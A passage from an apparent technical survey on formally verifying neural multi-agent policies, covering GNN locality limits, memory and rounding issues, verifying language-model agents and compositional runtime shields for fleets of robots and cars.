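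Hard attention doesn't make verification decidable either, since the undecidability proof for transformers uses it.

### Information from the whole fleet

Barrier certificates for each agent and the check of all small tree shapes both require an agent's action to depend only on a limited neighborhood. A GNN without a global readout meets this requirement if each node has a limited number of neighbors.

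Such a network often can't distinguish graphs of different sizes. Schwarzentruber proves this with color refinement, a procedure that colors each node by its label and then repeatedly recolors it according to its own color and its neighbors' colors. If color refinement can't separate two nodes, neither can a GNN without a readout. In a ring of robots with equal labels, every robot has two neighbors of its own color, so all the robots still share one color after each round. The network therefore gives the same output in a ring of 5 as in a ring of 5,000.

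A readout that sums over all nodes can give each robot the number of nodes, n. A neuron that computes max(0, n − N) can then cause failures only above size N, however large N is. A policy whose readout averages over the nodes doesn't receive n, but it can still be unsafe. For example, the vehicle policy that used the average gap failed with eight vehicles.

Removing the readout restores locality, but the policy then can't distinguish situations that look the same from every neighborhood. A robot can't distinguish one ring of six robots from two separate rings of three, so it can't determine whether a message could reach all six. Schwarzentruber shows two 20-node graphs in which every node has three neighbors. Only one contains loops of four nodes, but no GNN of this kind can distinguish the two graphs.

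Designers who need global information can limit it to a few levels, such as "aisle empty", "partly full" and "full". A proof can then treat the level as freely chosen by the environment and show that the policy is safe at every level. The policy must be safe even when the reported level is wrong, so it is more cautious than it would need to be if the level were always correct.

Another option is to let information flow only one way, for example from each vehicle to those behind it. For ReLU networks without a readout, this makes verification decidable, and Schwarzentruber notes that the problem is NP-complete if the number of layers is fixed.

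### Memory with too many states

A recurrent policy whose memory consists of real numbers has infinitely many local states, so a model checker can't search them all. Storing each number in 8 bits makes the number of states finite, but a memory of 32 numbers still has 2²⁵⁶ possible states, or about 10⁷⁷, far too many to search.

A verifier can group these memories into fewer abstract states, but Marzari and colleagues point out that their number still grows exponentially with the number of values in memory. The groups may also contain memories that can't occur, which leads to false alarms.

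Giving the policy little memory from the start is usually better. Mohsenvand tested this on depth-first search, which explores a graph by following one path as far as possible before backing up. For each node, the network has to output the node from which the search reached it. Training used graphs of at most 16 nodes. On graphs of 64 nodes, a network that carried real numbers from one pass to the next was right for 73% of nodes. A version that carried only bits was right for every node on graphs of 64, 96 and 128 nodes.

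The real-valued memory failed because errors built up along long paths. At training depths, the correct answer's score was about 15 above the best wrong one, but deeper in the search the difference shrank to between 4.4 and −0.6. The successful version also compared node positions directly, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the memory type. A version that carried bits but read the positions as encoded numbers was exact at 64 nodes but not at 128.

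Limited precision also affects how a transformer locates items in a long history. Sälzer and colleagues note that position signals with a fixed number of bits must eventually repeat. An 8-bit signal has only 256 values, so in a history of 257 events, at least two share a value.

### Rounding

Most proofs assume that a sum is exact and doesn't depend on the order of its terms, but floating-point sums are rounded and can depend on the order. The standard 16-bit format can represent every whole number up to 2,048 but not 2,049, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048. If a robot adds signals of 1 from 4,000 others one at a time, the total stops at 2,048, but if it sums two groups of 2,000 and then combines them, the total is 4,000. A rule to stop when the total exceeds 3,000 works only in the second case. Hardware often adds in a 32-bit format, where a total built up by adding 1 at a time stops at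 16,777,216.

Rounding can therefore make identical robots act differently when their neighbors appear in a different order. It can also make a policy's behavior depend on the computer that runs it. Mohsenvand reports that the same trained model's accuracy could differ by up to 3 percentage points between a CPU and a GPU.

Taking a maximum only compares numbers, so it adds no rounding error and gives the same result in any order. For sums, a proof can require a safety margin larger than the rounding error. When a program adds n numbers one after another in 32-bit floating point, the error can reach roughly n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. A tiny margin is enough for ten neighbors, but no fixed margin is enough for every n, so limiting the number of neighbors helps here too.

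Fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, add exactly until the sum exceeds their range. Designs handle this overflow differently, so the proof has to use the same rule as the robot. An 8-bit counter that stays at its maximum of 255 acts like a capped count, but one that wraps around shows 0 for 256 robots, so the policy could mistake a crowded aisle for an empty one.

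### Agents that differ

Many cutoff proofs let an extra agent copy everything agent 1 does. This argument fails if the agents have different weights, for example because one warehouse fine-tuned its robots on its own floor plan. If robots keep learning while they work, their policy may differ from the one in the proof a day later.

If there are only a few versions, a proof can treat each as a separate template. The work grows with the number of versions, because a proof that would check every pair of agents must instead check every pair of versions. Ten versions require 55 checks, including pairs of the same version. Continued learning produces a new version with every update.

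Some invariants don't require identical agents. In the line of vehicles, the proof assumes nothing about the vehicle ahead except that it doesn't reverse, so each network only has to pass its own two checks. Certifying fifty different networks therefore takes 100 evaluations, and retraining one adds two more. This kind of proof is possible only if each agent can stay safe without the others' cooperation.

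### Agents that exchange free text

All these proofs also need a transition model, which describes what can happen after each action. For physical robots, this model may be inaccurate. Marzari and colleagues note that most verification methods assume the dynamics are known or closely approximated. For language-model agents that exchange free text, nobody has a usable model of how a message changes what its reader does next. One-bit messages are enough to make verification undecidable in a token ring, and these agents' messages carry far more than one bit.

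One repair is to limit the language model to a few actions and have ordinary software enforce the rules. In the shared aisle, the software could keep track of the token and accept only the commands "enter", "leave" and "pass the token on". The proof then covers any command the model might choose at any time, so at most one robot holds the token, whatever the agents write to each other. But a model could keep the token forever, so the proof guarantees safety but not progress.

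For groups of agents that reason together, *VACS* (2026) also restricts the messages. Each agent has a shield, a filter that corrects unsafe actions. The proof for each shield assumes that messages from other agents satisfy declared conditions, written in a shared set of symbols that a verifier can check. The guarantees cover only agents that act in synchronized rounds.

If agents still write ordinary sentences, something has to translate them into symbols, and the translation can be wrong. Mohsenvand had the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extract family relations from short stories in the CLUTRR benchmark. It identified 88.6% of the stated relations correctly, but it named a relation for 31% of the pairs with no stated relation. A proof that starts from the symbols doesn't cover these errors.

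### Proving an extracted rule instead of the network

Sometimes people can extract a table, decision tree or program from a network and prove the extracted version safe instead. If a vehicle's network reads two gaps, each capped at 10, it has 100 possible inputs, and a table with 100 entries reproduces it exactly. With ten sensor readings of 8 bits each, the table would need about 10²⁴ entries.

For larger networks, people usually train a simpler model to imitate the original. The simpler model may be less accurate, as the decision trees for communication policies were, and a proof about it applies in full only if it runs in place of the original.

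Mohsenvand avoided this loss by designing a network that people can read out exactly. The task was to answer questions about ancestry from a list of statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker." A language model with fixed weights processed each sentence, and a small trained network combined the facts. The small network stored three bits for every pair of mentions of people, and these bits could switch on but never off. Each of its decisions depended only on a few bits and a short description of the input, so its behavior fits in a finite table.

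Two checks on this table prove that the network is right for lists of any length:

- **It never wrongly answers "yes".** If the person in question is not a descendant, everyone in the list is either a descendant of the supposed ancestor or not. The proof maps the list onto a small template with these two kinds of people. Every bit that switches on in the real list also switches on in the template. If the network answers "no" on the template, it therefore answers "no" on every such list.
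- **It never misses a "yes".** Each pass can join two chains of statements into one that is twice as long. A chain of L statements thus takes about log₂ L passes plus a constant, or ten plus the constant for 1,000 statements. Further statements can't switch any bits off.

Of 28 training runs, 23 learned the task, and all 23 resulting networks passed both checks. Lean also checked the proof for nine of them. The networks from the other five runs failed. One of these had answered all 3,000 random test cases correctly when it could run until nothing changed. The proof attempt showed that it needed two passes per statement, more than it got in normal use, so it was wrong for chains of four or more statements.

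The networks were trained on lists of at most 16 statements. Combined with Qwen2.5-7B, they answered every test question correctly on lists of up to 1,000, while Qwen2.5-7B alone was right 44% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The proofs assume that nobody is their own ancestor, that each statement and question names two different people, and that the language model reads the sentences correctly, which it did for all but 2 of 24,192 test sentences.

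This design does worse on less regular text. On the CLUTRR stories, a version that stored yes-or-no bits was right only 34.6% of the time, because a single misread relation could cause errors for many pairs of people. Storing the language model's confidence instead, and training a small extra component to read its internal state, raised accuracy to 64.6%, but Mohsenvand's proof doesn't cover this improved version.

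These networks answer questions rather than act in an environment, so proving a policy safe in the same way would also require an invariant for the closed loop. The method depends on an architecture with a few bits of memory that never switch off, which ordinary transformers don't have.

### Blocking unsafe actions at run time

A runtime shield leaves the network unchanged and blocks actions that would violate a proved invariant. In the line of vehicles, a shield can cap each speed at g − 1, where g is the gap ahead. Every gap then stays at 1 or more, whatever speeds the network outputs, so even the policy that failed with eight vehicles becomes safe in lines of any length.

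The proof doesn't depend on the network, so counting neurons, weak attention, real-valued memory and retraining can no longer make the system unsafe. The transition model and the shield's own calculations must still be correct. In this example, the shield reads one gap, so each vehicle needs the same small amount of computation whether the line has 5 vehicles or 5,000.

For more complicated systems, a program computes the shield. It starts with the set of all states that aren't bad and repeatedly removes any state from which no action is guaranteed to lead to a state still in the set. When there are no more states to remove, the set is an inductive invariant, and the shield allows only actions guaranteed to stay within it. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, so one shield for a whole fleet soon becomes impossible to compute.

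*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) computes a separate shield for each agent. In its main example, a line of cars must keep every gap above 0 and below 200 meters. The environment drives the front car. Every other car sees its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and each second it chooses to brake, accelerate or keep its speed. If we count speeds in steps of 2 meters per second and gaps in whole meters, one car's shield must cover about 51,000 combinations, while a single shield for a line of ten cars would have to cover about 5 × 10³².

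At first, no such shield existed for most of the cars. A car can't stop the one behind from hitting it, and after a crash it stands still, so it can't avoid the car ahead if that car reverses. Brorholt and colleagues solved this by letting the proof for each car except the rear one assume that the car behind never hits it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. The proof for the rear car needs no such assumption, so the guarantees can be established from the back of the line to the front without circular reasoning.

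Separate shields reduced computation time from hours to seconds in the case studies. The proof rule applies to a fixed number of agents, but all cars between the rear car and the front car face the same problem. Induction from back to front therefore shows that one shield for the rear car and one for the cars in between are enough for a line of any length.

Other methods also make shields smaller. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) divides the states and the safety requirement into smaller models, computes a shield for each and combines the shields. Some multi-agent shields merge when agents come close together. Brorholt and colleagues point out that these shields cover only a fixed number of future steps, so they don't guarantee safety forever.

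Several studies found that shields need not reduce performance. In Brorholt and colleagues' experiments, using shields during training produced much better policies for the same amount of training. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that shields improved safety while task performance stayed the same or rose. However, Marzari and colleagues write that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small domains with discrete states.

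Separate shields can rule out the best outcome when safety depends on coordination. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination (1, 1) is unsafe. A shield that must be safe whatever the other agent does can allow only 0. If the best outcome requires one agent to choose 1, the agents cannot reach it.

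Adalat and colleagues restore such outcomes with contracts. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 may choose freely. A program checks all the agents' promises together, then gives each agent a shield that also enforces that agent's promise. In one test environment, doors stay open only while an agent stands on a plate. Shields built without contracts keep the runner out of the doorways, because the agents on the plates might leave. Under a contract, those agents must stay until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through.

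In three of the six environments, no set of separate shields could enforce the full safety requirement. Where separate shields existed, contracts raised the reward close to that of a single shield for the whole team. The agents can keep learning without losing the guarantee, as long as they change contracts only between episodes.

These contracts don't scale as easily as the shields for the line of cars. The check covers a fixed team and combines the environment's states with those of a small monitor for each agent's promise. If each monitor has three states, the monitors alone have about 59,000 combinations for ten agents and 3.5 billion for twenty. A promise by agent 2 also doesn't cover an agent that joins later. To cover every team size, a contract has to assign duties by a rule that applies to every agent, as the token ring does.
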